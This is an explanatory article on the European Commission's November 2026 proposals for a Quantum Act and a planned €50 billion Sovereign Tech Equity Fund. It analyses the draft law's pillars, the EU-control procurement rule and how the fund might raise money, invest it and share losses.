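# The EU's planned €50 billion Sovereign Tech Equity Fund and the Quantum Act

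## What the Commission announced on 25 November 2026

On 25 November 2026, the European Commission announced plans for a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund (STEF), which would buy stakes in European companies working on artificial intelligence, quantum computing and other technologies it regards as critical. On the same day, the Commission proposed a Quantum Act, a law for turning European quantum research into products and preparing computer systems for future quantum computers that can break today's encryption.

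Officials gave the fund a target size of €50 billion, ten times the size of the Scaleup Europe Fund, an earlier EU public-private fund for technology companies. The draft law fixes no budget, and the Commission hopes to use public money to attract private investors.

The plan responds to a long-standing fear among EU officials that the continent's best young companies move abroad or sell themselves to foreign buyers when they need money to grow (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU proposes €50bn Sovereign Tech Equity Fund for AI and quantum*). The Commission connects this with technological sovereignty, its term for the aim of obtaining and running critical technology without depending on foreign suppliers or governments.

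### The months before the announcement

In December 2023 the 27 member states signed a declaration with the "ultimate aim" of making the EU the "quantum valley of the world". The Commission promised a quantum strategy and a quantum act in January 2025 and published the strategy that July. *Quantum act* (2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, traces this history and gives the economic reason for a law. The EU and its member states together spend more public money on quantum technology than anyone except China, but private investment lags well behind that in the United States. The public spending came to more than €11 billion in the five years before July 2025, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes Quantum Act to boost quantum technology industry* (2026).

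Funding for the next stage remained undecided until shortly before the announcement. Belfiore (2026) reported in *Quantum Act européen* that officials at a European Parliament session in early September 2026 described a future Act with no dedicated budget. On 13 November, after a summit in Dublin, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen estimated that the EU needed €500 billion to compete in AI, according to trend.at's *EU braucht 500 Milliarden Euro für KI-Wettbewerb* (2026). The money would go to computing power and the EU's own advanced models, among other things, and she promised a proposal on how to finance technological sovereignty. A week later, the European Parliament's researchers still listed three options for financing the quantum industry. The most modest left investment to private finance, and the most ambitious would create dedicated EU tools that combine EU and national money.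 As officials have since described it, the fund is closest to the most ambitious option.

The Act's date also slipped. The Commission's agenda had listed it for 18 November, according to The European Post's *Quantum Chip Makers Await The EU Quantum Act Due On 18 November* (2026), and the Parliament's researchers then expected it on the 24th.

### The day itself

The *Financial Times* first reported the fund, citing two officials, and the Commission confirmed it hours later. Drafts of the Quantum Act had already leaked, and on the morning of the 25th *EU unveils Quantum Act to turn Europe's research lead into industry* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited them in reporting that the law would favour European suppliers. A Commission official also briefed reporters anonymously before the launch, according to *EU plans to set up €50bn fund to support European tech companies* (Kitson, 2026). Much of what the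 public knows about the fund therefore comes from unnamed sources.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for Tech Sovereignty, Security and Democracy, spoke when the Commission presented the Act in Strasbourg. According to Stanciuc's account of the fund's launch, she argued that no company should have to leave Europe for lack of money and said the fund would cover all technologies the EU deems critical, not just quantum.

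The Commission wrote much less about the fund in its online press notice, *Commission proposes Quantum Act and new Sovereign Tech Equity Fund*. The fund appears in the title, but the text gives it only one sentence, which states that the proposal "also lays the groundwork" for it. The notice gives no amount. Virkkunen's statement there covers research, industrial capacity, supply chains and cyber risks, but not the fund. Newspapers and news sites emphasized the fund instead, and some merged the two announcements. For example, the headline of Euronews' *EU unveils €50 billion quantum industry investment plans* (2026) links the full sum to quantum alone, although several industries would share it.

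### Quantum computing, communication and sensing

Quantum technologies use the behaviour of matter and light at the scale of atoms and single particles. An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each of which is either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can be in a combination of both states until they are measured. A well-designed program makes these combinations interfere so that the right answer becomes the likely one. This gives large advantages on certain problems, such as simulating molecules or splitting very large numbers into their prime factors, and little or none on many others. Factoring matters to governments because much of today's encryption relies on its being hard. Post-quantum cryptography replaces that encryption with methods that run on ordinary computers and that a quantum computer should not be able to break. Quantum communication sends information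 in the states of single particles, usually of light. An eavesdropper who measures the particles disturbs them, which the sender and receiver can detect. Quantum sensing also relies on this sensitivity to disturbance. Atoms respond to tiny changes in gravity, magnetic fields or motion, so they make very precise instruments, which could for instance let a ship or an aircraft navigate without satellites.

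### How an equity fund works

Equity means ownership shares in a company, which an investor receives in exchange for money that the company does not have to repay. Suppose a company is valued at €800 million and an investor puts in €200 million for a new factory. The investor then owns a fifth of a company worth €1 billion. If somebody later buys the whole company for €3 billion, and it has issued no further shares, the investor receives €600 million. If the company goes bankrupt, the investor will probably lose everything. The company would have to repay a loan of the same size with interest whether or not the factory succeeded, which is hard for a business that may be years away from steady sales. With a research grant, the state pays for specified work, which, as GeekRadar's *Europe’s Quantum Act has a €50 billion target* (2026) points out, differs from sharing in a company's gains and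 losses.

The €200 million in this example is the investor's ticket, the amount one investor puts into one company in a single investment. Young technology companies usually raise money in several rounds, with larger tickets in later rounds. Early rounds pay for a prototype and a small team. Once the product works, companies need late-stage capital to expand, often €100 million or more.

The Scaleup Europe Fund operates at this late stage. In *EU plans new Scaleup Europe Fund for AI and quantum tech*, Gülen (2025) reported that the fund's stated purpose, when the Commission was planning it in May 2025, was to close a "clear funding gap" for companies that need over €100 million. Digital Watch's *European Commission backs €5 billion fund for AI and deep tech* says it provides late-stage growth capital in fields including AI, quantum computing, semiconductors and biotechnology. The private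 equity firm EQT manages the fund, which made its first investments in autumn 2026, starting with the Finnish satellite company ICEYE. The Sovereign Tech Equity Fund would make many of the same kinds of investments, but larger ones. Stanciuc adds that they would also be riskier and run for longer than those of existing EU schemes.

The EU's long-term budget and the EIB Group are the two public sources of money relevant to what follows. The budget, formally the multiannual financial framework, sets spending limits for seven years at a time. The current one ends in 2027, and the next runs from 2028 to 2034. The EIB Group consists of the European Investment Bank, a public bank owned by the member states, and its venture arm, the European Investment Fund. The Commission has said that it will work with the EIB Group, the member states and other partners to establish the fund.

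### The draft law, the fund and the €50 billion

The announcement bundled together a draft law, a plan for a fund and a number, and each has a different standing.

The Commission has formally proposed the Quantum Act, a 94-page draft law, but the fund does not exist yet. *European Commission Proposes a €50 Billion Sovereign Tech Equity Fund* (2026), an article on the hedge-fund news site HedgeCo, quotes the draft as referring to "equity financing for strategic quantum companies and projects under STEF". According to GeekRadar, which draws on the Commission's published questions and answers, the EU "could take a stake" in the fund alongside governments and other public or private investors. The Act would thus give the EU a legal basis for taking part, but the partners would still have to set up the fund and agree on how to run it. The phrase quoted from the draft covers only quantum companies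 and projects, while the wider reach to AI, chips, cybersecurity and biotechnology appears in Virkkunen's remarks and the Commission's explanatory material.

The €50 billion figure is the least firm of the three. Virkkunen described it as the fund's targeted scale, according to GeekRadar's account of a Reuters report, and as a "starting point", according to HedgeCo. These descriptions differ slightly, since "starting point" suggests that more money will follow, while the fund could fall short of a target. Le Monde Informatique's *Quantum Act* (2026) said the fund could mobilise up to €50 billion, credited the figure to the *Financial Times* and Reuters, and added that no official amount had been settled. None of these versions is a commitment. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, backs the figure, which gives it political weight but does not provide any funding.

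Xinhua cites the Commission as saying that the proposed Quantum Act allocates no fixed budget for future quantum funding, which will depend on the EU's long-term budget and the rules of the relevant programmes. Stanciuc (2026), in *What the EU Quantum Act changes for quantum companies?*, likewise reported that the draft leaves research funding to the next EU budget. Both statements concern quantum funding in general, but the fund's size also depends on the budget talks. As of 25 November, quantum companies had no reserved share of the €50 billion and no date from which they could apply.

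Comparisons of the €50 billion with von der Leyen's €500 billion, common in the press, are shaky because accounts differ on what the larger sum would pay for. In Dublin, von der Leyen gave it as the cost of making the EU competitive in AI. By the launch, Kitson was giving it as the cost of "broader autonomy" and HedgeCo as the cost of technological sovereignty, both wider aims that ought to cost more.

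### How the proposal could become law

The Commission drafts EU laws but cannot pass them. It sends most proposals to the European Parliament, whose members EU citizens elect directly, and the Council of the EU, which is made up of ministers from the 27 national governments. Each works out its own amendments. The Parliament votes first in committee and then as a whole. The Council normally needs a qualified majority, meaning at least 55 per cent of the member states with at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Negotiators from the two bodies then meet with the Commission to settle on a common text, which becomes law only if both the Parliament and the Council adopt it. Either can rewrite or delete the clauses on the fund.

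The European Commission proposed the Quantum Act as an EU regulation, the likely form named in its early consultation document, *Call for evidence for an impact assessment*. A regulation applies directly in every member state, whereas a directive requires each national parliament to write its own law. The Commission prepared the proposal under treaty articles on industrial policy and research.

How long this will take is uncertain. The European Chips Act, an earlier law supporting a single technology industry, took about nineteen months from proposal to entry into force. At that pace, the Quantum Act would enter into force in mid-2028, some months after the next long-term budget begins.

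That budget has a separate and harder approval process. All 27 governments in the Council must agree to it, and the Parliament must consent. A single government can therefore hold up the budget that the fund's public money depends on, though it could not block the Quantum Act alone. EU leaders discussed the budget at a summit in the week of the announcement but did not reach a deal.

In early December 2026 the Parliament and the Council had yet to work out their positions on the Quantum Act. The first reactions came from researchers and were mostly favourable. In *Tech-Souveränität* (Kettemann, Gasser and colleagues, 2026), a set of expert statements that the Science Media Center Germany published on 26 November, researchers credited the Commission with understanding the field's strategic importance and said that a quantum industry now needed reliable conditions in which to develop. At a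 quantum conference in Dublin, the sector also backed the plan but pointed to gaps in materials and components, according to *Quantum leaders back EU’s Quantum Act but flag gaps at Dublin conference* (Stanciuc, 2026).

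## What the Quantum Act would do

The Quantum Act grew out of the Quantum Europe Strategy, a July 2025 policy paper in which the Commission aimed to make Europe a global leader in quantum technology by 2030. The Commission argued that Europe does excellent quantum science but has failed to turn it into economic success. ERA Portal Austria (2025) gives the reasons as fragmented structures, too little coordination, and less funding than in the United States and China. The Commission planned measures on research, infrastructure, the network of quantum companies, space and dual-use (civilian and military) applications, and skills.

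The Commission could start on some of this without a new law. It began to widen the role of the European High-Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), a partnership of the EU, national governments and industry that manages Europe's public supercomputers. EuroHPC would take over quantum work that then belonged to Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme. In a paper, the Council of the EU justified the transfer by citing the close relationship between quantum computing and supercomputing and the need for a more coherent approach to EU and national work. Science|Business' *EU unveils plan to boost quantum research and innovation* reported that the rules for linking EU and national programmes had to wait for the Quantum Act.

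On 29 October 2025 the Commission opened a call for evidence, an early consultation that ran for four weeks. Agence Europe's *European Commission opens initial call for evidence to shape its legislation* and the European Parliament's file on the Act both gave the second quarter of 2026 as the date for the proposal. The consultation document, the Commission's *EU Quantum Act*, gave the second half of 2026.

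The Commission missed its second-quarter target for the proposal. At the end of July, France and Germany jointly asked for an Act with seven priorities, including public procurement, financing, governance and international cooperation (Tar and Newman, 2026, *EU Quantum Act needs procurement, funding, governance focus, say France and Germany*). As late as 3 September, the Commission official Thomas Skordas said that internal delays could push the proposal into 2027 (Tar, 2026, *EU Quantum Act could arrive this year to support industry scale-up*). The Commission presented it almost five months after the second quarter ended.

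According to the Parliament's research service, the Commission prepared the Quantum Act under Articles 173, 180 and 184 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU. Article 173 lets the EU support industry but does not let it harmonise national laws. The European Chips Act faced the same limit, so its drafters added Article 114, which covers the single market. Rules that bind every public buyer in the EU would probably need a similar addition to the Quantum Act's legal basis.

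The proposal has three pillars: research, bringing quantum technology into use, and the security of systems and supplies.

### Research: one framework for EU and national programmes

The Quantum Europe Framework Initiative would bring national quantum programmes under one EU strategy. Until now, member states have mostly run their own. France, for example, has put €500 million into domestic companies, as Stanciuc notes. Five days before the launch, the Parliament's researchers wrote that the EU could either keep its separate national and European programmes or create a single framework with binding objectives, possibly with EuroHPC in charge. The Commission chose a single framework. The draft sets development and cooperation goals for member states, according to the introduction to Kettemann et al., but governments would still decide how much of their own money to spend.

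EuroHPC "or its successor" would be the main body carrying out the EU's share of the work, according to EUbusiness' *EU proposes sovereign tech equity fund in boost for quantum research* (2026). The wording allows for a different body under the next long-term budget. EuroHPC would run funding competitions and build shared facilities for testing and quantum communication inside the EU. A new network of leading research institutes would give scientists access to one another's laboratories, so that a group could test an idea without owning every instrument required.

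The main funding competitions, which the Commission calls Grand Challenges, would each target an engineering problem that holds the whole field back. One of the Commission's examples is a quantum computer that keeps working when errors occur. Long programs need this because errors accumulate. If each operation fails once in a thousand times, a program of 1,000 operations has about a 37 per cent chance of running without an error (0.999 to the power of 1,000). For 10,000 operations the chance falls to about 0.005 per cent, and breaking today's encryption would take billions of operations. Error correction spreads the information of one reliable qubit over many unreliable ones, so that the machine can find and repair faults as it runs. Common designs need hundreds or thousands of physical qubits for each reliable one, and nobody can yet build and control a machine large enough for the most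 demanding programs.

Another example is navigation without satellite signals. A ship or aircraft can already estimate its position by measuring its own acceleration and rotation, but small errors add up and the estimate drifts. With sensors that use atoms, the estimate could drift much less. However, these instruments fill a laboratory bench and are difficult to operate on a ship or aircraft that shakes.

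The Act would give Grand Challenge competitions a permanent place in a common framework. They do not depend on it, as the 2025 strategy had already planned two pilots for the years up to 2027. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists a EuroHPC call for one in quantum computing. Its second phase is for companies moving from a prototype to a product they can sell. They must show that their machine has commercial potential and works with existing industrial systems. The support is long-term financing through InvestEU, which uses EU budget guarantees to encourage investment, with an extra €100 million from Horizon Europe.

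It would also support shared infrastructure across Europe, including quantum computers, quantum simulators and medical imaging that uses quantum effects. Quantum simulators imitate one physical system, such as a magnetic material, and cannot run arbitrary programs. Researchers would find these machines through a common service platform, which would also list emulators, ordinary computers that imitate quantum ones. Researchers can use emulators to catch mistakes in small programs before using scarce time on the real hardware. GeekRadar points out that finding a machine on the platform would not give anyone the right to use it, since each facility would keep its own rules for allocating time.

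### Industry: hubs, acceleration centres and strategic projects

The second pillar is for companies that have a working device but no product. A small number of Quantum Technology and Innovation Hubs would concentrate expertise and offer these companies engineering help, equipment and training. The draft also requires at least one acceleration centre in each of the 27 member states. This would spread support geographically, which makes it easier to win backing for the Act from governments of countries with few quantum companies.

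At the European Parliament session in early September, officials called for consolidating the European quantum sector without stifling competition, Belfiore reported. Fewer, larger companies would be better able to pay for factories and win foreign customers, but a support centre in every country is more likely to produce many small companies.

The provision on strategic projects favours concentrating support on selected projects. Those that are ready for the market could receive strategic status, which would give them easier access to EU funding for expanding production but would not itself provide a grant. The EU already uses the same label in its Critical Raw Materials Act. Mines and processing plants with that status get faster permits and help finding finance, but many still have to raise most of their money elsewhere. Strategic quantum projects would be in a similar position, with the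 fund as one possible investor.

According to Kettemann and colleagues, only companies that are under EU control or meet strict conditions could join selected strategic projects in infrastructure and industry. The restriction also covers critical components. The European Defence Fund, which pays for joint military research, similarly allows a foreign-owned company to receive money if its host government guarantees that the owner cannot interfere with the work or obtain sensitive information.

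In this pillar, too, the Commission proposed more than the intermediate of the three options that the Parliament's researchers described. That option would have paid only for a limited expansion of pilot lines, which are small production facilities where companies test manufacturing methods before building a factory. The proposal is closer to the most ambitious option, which also included strategic projects, support for smaller companies and special eligibility rules in public procurement.

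### Security: supply chains and encryption

Under the third pillar, the Commission and the member states would monitor the quantum industry's supply chains, identify critical suppliers and components, and try to reduce the risks. The Parliament's researchers noted that the EU currently has limited knowledge of where its dependencies lie, and that foreign investment screening and export controls do not cover all the same technologies. As a result, a government might be able to stop a company from exporting a sensitive device but not to stop a foreign buyer from acquiring the company.

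Monitoring has to extend beyond the companies that build quantum computers to their suppliers and the materials those suppliers need. Many designs, for example, work only at temperatures close to absolute zero. Europe has a leading manufacturer of the necessary refrigerators, the Finnish company Bluefors, but the refrigerators need helium-3, a very rare gas. Most helium-3 comes from the decay of tritium, a material used in nuclear weapons, and the main stocks have been in the United States and Russia.

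The other part of this pillar concerns ordinary digital systems. The Act would coordinate their move to post-quantum cryptography, monitor member states' preparedness, and set deadlines for them. No existing quantum computer can break widely used encryption, but an attacker can record encrypted messages now and read them once one can. Governments also keep equipment for many years, so some of what they buy today could still be in use by then.

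The Act would also require public administrations covered by NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity law, to ask for post-quantum products in certain digital purchases. This would apply to procurement procedures started at least six months after the Act enters into force. The Commission envisages that buyers would document a plan for switching later if no suitable product exists. This exception is reasonable because some specialised equipment has no post-quantum version yet, but its value will depend on whether anyone checks the plans.

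In a June 2025 roadmap, national cybersecurity authorities and the Commission recommended that the member states begin the transition by the end of 2026 and protect their high-risk systems by the end of 2030. If the Quantum Act takes as long to pass as the Chips Act did, the procurement rule will first apply around the beginning of 2029, less than two years before the 2030 target. Large public purchases can take that long on their own, so administrations that wait for the legal obligation are likely to miss the target.

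### The procurement rule and the EU-control test

The Act's strictest provision is a separate rule on purchases of quantum technology itself. According to Stanciuc's account of the draft, public bodies could buy it only from EU-controlled companies, meaning those not controlled by any non-EU government, business or citizen. A European subsidiary of an American or Chinese group would not qualify, even if all its offices, factories and engineers were in the EU.

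The rule would also cover subcontractors, so a European company could not win a contract and then pass the work to a foreign-controlled one. The Commission could also require that certain critical parts come only from EU-controlled suppliers. The only exception would be for partners that the EU has approved through agreements with their home countries.

Much depends on how the Quantum Act defines "control". The European Defence Fund's rules define it as the ability to exercise decisive influence over a company, directly or through other companies. If the Act works in the same way, control will depend on more than the size of a shareholding. A start-up would probably pass if an American venture fund owned 30 per cent of it and held one of seven board seats, because the European shareholders could outvote the fund. If the fund owned only 20 per cent but could veto the budget and the choice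 of chief executive, it might have decisive influence, and the start-up could fail the test. Venture investors often ask for such vetoes, so young companies would have to check their investment contracts against the Act.

The Commission's own explanatory material, as summarized by GeekRadar, describes the rule as less strict. A supplier's eligibility would depend "in part" on who controls the company, and also on the EU's international commitments. A single imported part would not by itself decide whether a bid qualified. The two accounts are compatible on parts if only the components that the Commission names must come from EU-controlled suppliers. They are harder to reconcile on foreign bidders. The commitments probably include the World Trade Organization's Government Procurement Agreement, under which the EU opens many public contracts to companies from the United States, Japan, Britain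 and other members. China has not joined it. If membership counts as an approved agreement, the rule would mainly affect Chinese suppliers. If the EU has to approve each partner separately for quantum technology, American suppliers would also be excluded until the EU approves the United States.

The difference would affect purchases like the IBM quantum computer that the Basque government and IBM opened in San Sebastián in 2025. IBM's Spanish subsidiary would fail the control test, so under the strict reading a Spanish public body could make a similar deal only if the United States had become an approved partner. Chinese state media have already attacked the rule as discriminatory (Chu, 2026, *EU reportedly shuts China out of quantum procurement*). But the definition of an approved partner will matter more to American companies than to Chinese ones, because American companies have more quantum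 business in Europe to lose.

Besides checking ownership, public buyers would have to consider security of supply, whether the equipment works with other systems, and who will support it over its lifetime. These requirements could be harder for a start-up to meet than the control test, since a buyer has good reason to doubt that a company with 20 employees will still exist in ten years.

### Who would run it

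A Quantum Strategy Board, made up of the Commission and the member states, would coordinate national and European programmes. A European Quantum Alliance would bring together universities, research organisations and companies that make or might use quantum technology. The governments on the board control most of Europe's public research money, so their agreements can change what national programmes fund. The alliance can tell the board what industry needs, but its members don't control public research budgets.

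Including users is still useful because quantum companies know what they can build but know much less about what a hospital, bank or railway would pay for. If suppliers alone set a Grand Challenge's target, the result could be a technically advanced machine with no buyers.

### What the Act leaves out

The Act sets aside no money, so the hubs, acceleration centres, institute network and Grand Challenges all depend on the next long-term budget. Parliament and the Council could pass the whole Act and still leave the hubs with very little to offer. The procurement and encryption obligations, which need the least EU money, would apply anyway, although public buyers might face higher costs.

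According to EUbusiness, the fund would help finance the Framework Initiative. It could cover only part of the initiative, since equity and similar types of financing suit companies that expect to make profits. A network of research institutes has no shares to sell and a training programme earns little for investors to share, so those parts of the Act will need grants.

The draft also contains few rules on how people may use quantum technology, with hardly any provisions on technical standards, safety or banned practices. Kettemann and colleagues' introduction contrasts it with the EU's AI Act, which restricts certain uses of an existing technology because of their risks. Such rules are scarce in the Quantum Act because most quantum computers and communication systems are still research projects, and rules written now could fit the eventual products badly. But quantum sensors are already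 finding their first uses, some of them potentially military. Kettemann, a law professor at the University of Innsbruck, regards the omission as a missed opportunity to set ethical principles while the technology is still taking shape.

### From prototype to first public contract

A hypothetical example shows how the provisions would work together. A company of twelve physicists in Portugal has built a sensor that measures tiny differences in gravity, which can reveal cavities and water underground. The sensor works in their lab. A national railway would like to use it to find weak ground beneath its tracks, but will not buy an instrument that only its inventors have tested.

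The start-up first goes to the acceleration centre in Portugal and then to a hub with expertise in sensors. Engineers at the hub help make the laser system smaller and more robust. A shared test facility repeats the measurements outdoors, next to passing trains. The company now has results that the railway can trust, and a better idea of what each unit will cost to make.

Next it plans a €60 million production line and applies for strategic-project status. The status makes EU funding easier to get, but the company still has to find most of the money. An American investor offers €40 million for 55 per cent of the shares. If the founders accept, the start-up will no longer be EU-controlled, and it could lose its place in the strategic project and its access to the public buyers it built the sensor for. The founders could instead offer the investor a smaller stake without veto rights and try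 to raise the rest in Europe. The fund might invest if it exists by then, although the company may be too small for it.

The lasers come from Japan. This is a problem only if the Commission has named them as a critical part that must come from an EU-controlled supplier. If it has, the company must either redesign the sensor around a European laser, which could take a year or more, or hope the EU approves Japan as a partner.

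Finally, the publicly owned railway invites bids. The control test removes some foreign competitors, but the start-up still has to show that its sensor works with the railway's existing software and that somebody will repair it in eight years' time. The start-up signs a service agreement with a larger European engineering company, which also has to pass the control test because it is a subcontractor. If the contract includes a system for sending survey data to a public administration, the buyer may also have to ask for post-quantum encryption, and the start-up must be able to say who will deliver the updates.

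The company would be unlikely to sign this contract before 2030, because the Act would apply from mid-2028 and the hubs depend on the budget that starts that year. It would then have a paying customer and a record to show other railways. An American company might well offer to buy it, and the founders could sell, but under the strict reading of the rule the new owner could not bid for the next public contract unless the EU had approved the United States as a partner.

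## How the fund would raise and invest its money

The sensor company in that example needs €60 million for its production line. The fund would probably make much larger investments, in companies that need several hundred million euros at once and have outgrown the EU's existing funds. Officials have said who should supply the money, but they are still discussing the terms.

### Where the money would come from

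The Commission wants to combine money from EU programmes, the member states, the EIB Group and private investors. According to *European Commission Proposes a €50 Billion Sovereign Tech Equity Fund*, an official told reporters that public funding should be "a catalyst to crowd in private capital". Public funding crowds in private capital when private investors contribute money they would not have invested without it. This can work because a half-financed factory is worth little to its shareholders. If the fund promises €400 million towards a €700 million plant, other investors face less risk that the company will run out of money before production starts.

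One of the two unnamed officials in the *Financial Times* report hopes that EU money will serve as starting capital and mobilise up to €6 from the private sector for each euro invested. This figure comes from Kommersant's *FT* (2026), a Russian newspaper's summary of that report. The European Commission gives no ratio in its press notice.

At that ratio, one euro in every seven is public, so the €50 billion fund would combine about €7.1 billion of public money with €42.9 billion from private investors. *Why the EU's €50bn bet on AI and quantum* (Gupta, 2026) also gives a public share of about €7 billion.

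The official's wording is ambiguous, and the public share could be higher. If the €6 includes the public euro, the public share rises to €8.3 billion. If the €6 is for each euro from the EU budget alone, contributions from governments and the EIB Group are extra, and the public share could be much larger. The share also rises if private investors put in less than the official hopes. With four private euros for each public one, the fund would need €10 billion of public money to reach its target.

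How the partners would divide the €7.1 billion is unknown, but a recent programme suggests what they could contribute. The EIB Group has offered up to €1.25 billion for the second phase of the European Tech Champions Initiative, which invests in private funds, according to EIF's *Europe launches €80 billion investment alliance to scale up tech leaders* (2026). Paperjam's *Tech Champions* reports that Luxembourg is contributing €50 million. If the EIB Group gave the Sovereign Tech Equity Fund €1.25 billion and each of the 27 member states gave €50 million, they would supply €2.6 billion in total, and the EU budget would have to provide the other €4.5 billion. Germany and France could afford far more than Luxembourg.

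The private investors would probably be large institutions. The founding investors in the Scaleup Europe Fund include the Dutch pension fund ABP, the insurer Allianz, the bank Santander and Novo Holdings, which invests the wealth of a Danish foundation. That fund needs about €4 billion from investors other than the Commission, and the Sovereign Tech Equity Fund would need almost eleven times as much from private investors alone.

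Investors in this kind of fund rarely pay the whole amount at the start. They sign binding commitments, and the manager calls in the money as it finds companies to invest in. Funds also tend to raise these commitments in stages. The manager can begin investing once the founding investors sign at the first closing, and other investors join in later rounds. The Sovereign Tech Equity Fund could therefore start investing with far less than €50 billion. If it drew the public share evenly over the seven years of the next long-term budget, it would need about €1 billion a year from public sources.

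### Money in the fund or money mobilised

Press accounts differ on what the €50 billion includes. Kitson writes that the fund should total €50 billion, and Kommersant writes that the EU plans to attract that amount into it. But Business Quarter's *Europe proposes Quantum Act and investment fund* (2026) reports that officials are examining plans to "mobilise up to €50bn" through the fund, and Le Monde Informatique uses the same verb. Translation and paraphrase explain part of the difference, since Kommersant and Le Monde Informatique both rely on the *Financial Times*.

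In EU announcements, money "mobilised" often includes what other investors put into the same companies or projects without joining the fund. For example, the second phase of the European Tech Champions Initiative aims to raise up to €15 billion but to mobilise up to €80 billion.

If the €50 billion is a total of this kind, and private investors only match the public money inside the fund, the fund would hold €14.3 billion, twice the public share. The other €35.7 billion would come from outside investors who buy shares in the same funding rounds. When the fund invested €500 million in a company, the whole round would have to reach €1.75 billion on average. The French AI company Mistral raised about that much in September 2025, an exceptionally large round for Europe at the time.

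The €50 billion probably refers to money in the fund itself. Virkkunen used the figure to describe the fund's size, and comparisons with the €5 billion Scaleup Europe Fund only make sense if both figures count the same thing. The meaning will remain uncertain until the partners publish the fund's terms. Either way, most of the €50 billion would have to come from private investors, who have not yet promised it.

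### How many companies the fund could back

The Commission has not announced how much the fund would invest in each company on average. As an illustration, the table shows how many companies the fund could back at €500 million and €1 billion each.

| Money available for first investments | Companies at €500 million | Companies at €1 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| €50 billion, with no costs or reserves | 100 | 50 |
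| €30 billion, after fees and reserves | 60 | 30 |
| €14.3 billion, if the €50 billion includes outside investors | 28 | 14 |

The middle row is the most realistic if the fund itself raises €50 billion. A management fee of 1 per cent a year on the full amount would come to €7.5 billion over 15 years, slightly more than the public share, although managers usually charge less once they have invested the money. Funds also keep a reserve for second investments in companies, because their stake would otherwise shrink each time a company issued new shares to somebody else. The €30 billion assumes a reserve of €12.5 billion, a quarter of the total.

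Investments of this size only suit companies that are already valuable. An investor who pays €500 million for a tenth of a company values it at €5 billion. For example, ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, put €1.3 billion into Mistral's 2025 funding round for about 11 per cent of the shares.

Few quantum companies are near that point. The EU's quantum start-ups raised a total of about €1.1 billion from private investors in 2025, according to figures Stanciuc reports from the proposal. A single €1 billion investment would nearly equal that total. The fund therefore has to either cover other technologies so that it can invest €50 billion in large amounts, or make many smaller investments that existing EU funds could also make.

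### The existing EU funds, by size of investment

The Commission says the fund is needed because other EU funds can't make large enough investments. According to the official, the European Innovation Council can invest up to €30 million in a company and the Scaleup Europe Fund up to €300 million, but the EU lacks "larger tickets aimed to finance our strategic companies".

The European Innovation Council is an EU programme for young companies with new and risky technology. It has a budget of about €10 billion for 2021 to 2027, part of which pays for grants. Its investment arm, the European Innovation Council Fund, buys shares directly. The €30 million limit applies to its special call for strategic technologies.

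The Scaleup Europe Fund also buys shares directly. The Commission has committed €1 billion of the fund's €5 billion target, according to the European Innovation Council's *Scaleup Europe Fund*. The fund invests at least about €100 million in each company, including follow-on investments. It is open to companies that are in the EU or certain associated countries, or intend to move there. Stanciuc reports that the Commission hopes to expand the fund to €25 billion.

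The European Tech Champions Initiative is a fund of funds, through which the European Investment Fund (EIF) invests in private funds whose managers choose the companies. It began in 2023 with €3.75 billion and has supported 15 "mega-funds", generally of €1 billion or more. Its second phase would also back mid-sized funds of more than €300 million. The EIF expects the mega-funds to invest an average of €200 million in each company. Most companies would receive less, since €80 billion spread over the planned 1,500 companies is about €53 million each.

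The EIB Group also has a broader programme, TechEU, with a target of €70 billion for European technology by 2027. It isn't directly comparable with the equity funds because it includes loans and guarantees.

The Sovereign Tech Equity Fund would make investments above €300 million, although the Commission has set no minimum. A company that needs €800 million can currently ask the Scaleup Europe Fund for €300 million and two mega-funds for €200 million each, but it would still be €100 million short. It would have to persuade those three investors to accept the same valuation and sign at about the same time, then find a fourth, and any of the four could delay the deal. With €500 million from the Sovereign Tech Equity Fund, the company would need only one or two other investors.

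So the gap is clearest when one European public-private investor acts alone. The existing funds can already contribute to very large rounds if they act together, and they can also bring in foreign investors. The size limits of EU funds don't show whether enough strong companies fail to raise money in this range.

The gap could also shrink before the fund opens. A €300 million ticket is 6 per cent of a €5 billion fund. If the Scaleup Europe Fund grew to €25 billion and kept the same proportion, it could invest €1.5 billion in one company, more than the larger of the two tickets in the table. The Commission's two funds would then compete for the same companies, and probably for money from the same pension funds and insurers. The Commission could avoid this by giving the Sovereign Tech Equity Fund the slower and riskier projects.

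### Direct stakes or a fund of funds

Stanciuc and the HedgeCo article both describe direct stakes, meaning the fund itself would choose companies and hold their shares. The draft law's wording on equity financing would also allow a fund of funds.

It is hard to make large investments in single companies through a fund of funds. Private funds usually limit how much they put into one company, so that a single failure cannot ruin them. With a limit of 10 per cent, a private fund needs €5 billion before it can invest €500 million in one company, and few European funds for growing companies are that large. A fund of funds also adds a second layer of fees, because its own manager and the managers of the funds it invests in all charge fees.

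If the fund invested through private funds, dozens of managers with different specialities would pick the companies, and the Commission and national governments would find it harder to push for a favourite. With direct stakes, a single team would have to understand chip factories, AI models and drug development well enough to risk €1 billion on each. The fund could combine the two methods and take direct stakes only for the largest investments, but it would then overlap even more with the European Tech Champions Initiative.

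### Who would take the losses

The fund could treat public and private investors equally, or it could make public money absorb losses first. In the Scaleup Europe Fund, the Commission invests on equal terms with private investors. The Sovereign Tech Equity Fund may need to offer private investors better terms if its projects are riskier and it is to raise six private euros for each public one.

If the fund raised the full €50 billion and lost a fifth of it, its investors would lose €10 billion. On equal terms, each would lose 20 per cent of their investment, which is €1.4 billion for the public investors and €8.6 billion for the private ones. If public money took losses first, the public investors would lose their entire €7.1 billion and the private investors would lose the remaining €2.9 billion, less than 7 per cent of what they put in.

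This protection is limited because the public share is small. At six to one, public money can absorb losses of up to about 14 per cent of the fund, and private investors bear everything beyond that. At three to one, it could absorb 25 per cent. The Commission's aims therefore conflict, because attracting a high ratio of private money depends on protection that shrinks as the ratio rises.

Public investors could instead share losses equally and give up their profits, but this would add less than it seems to. If the fund doubled in value and the public investors took back only their €7.1 billion, private investors would earn about €50 billion in profit rather than €42.9 billion. Pension funds would welcome the extra profit, but those that worry about losing their members' savings would probably care more about protection against losses.

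Investing on equal terms is also legally simpler. When a government invests on the same terms as private investors who put in substantial sums, EU rules generally do not treat its contribution as state aid. If national governments took losses first, the Commission's competition officials would probably have to review and approve the arrangement.

### Holding period, votes and management

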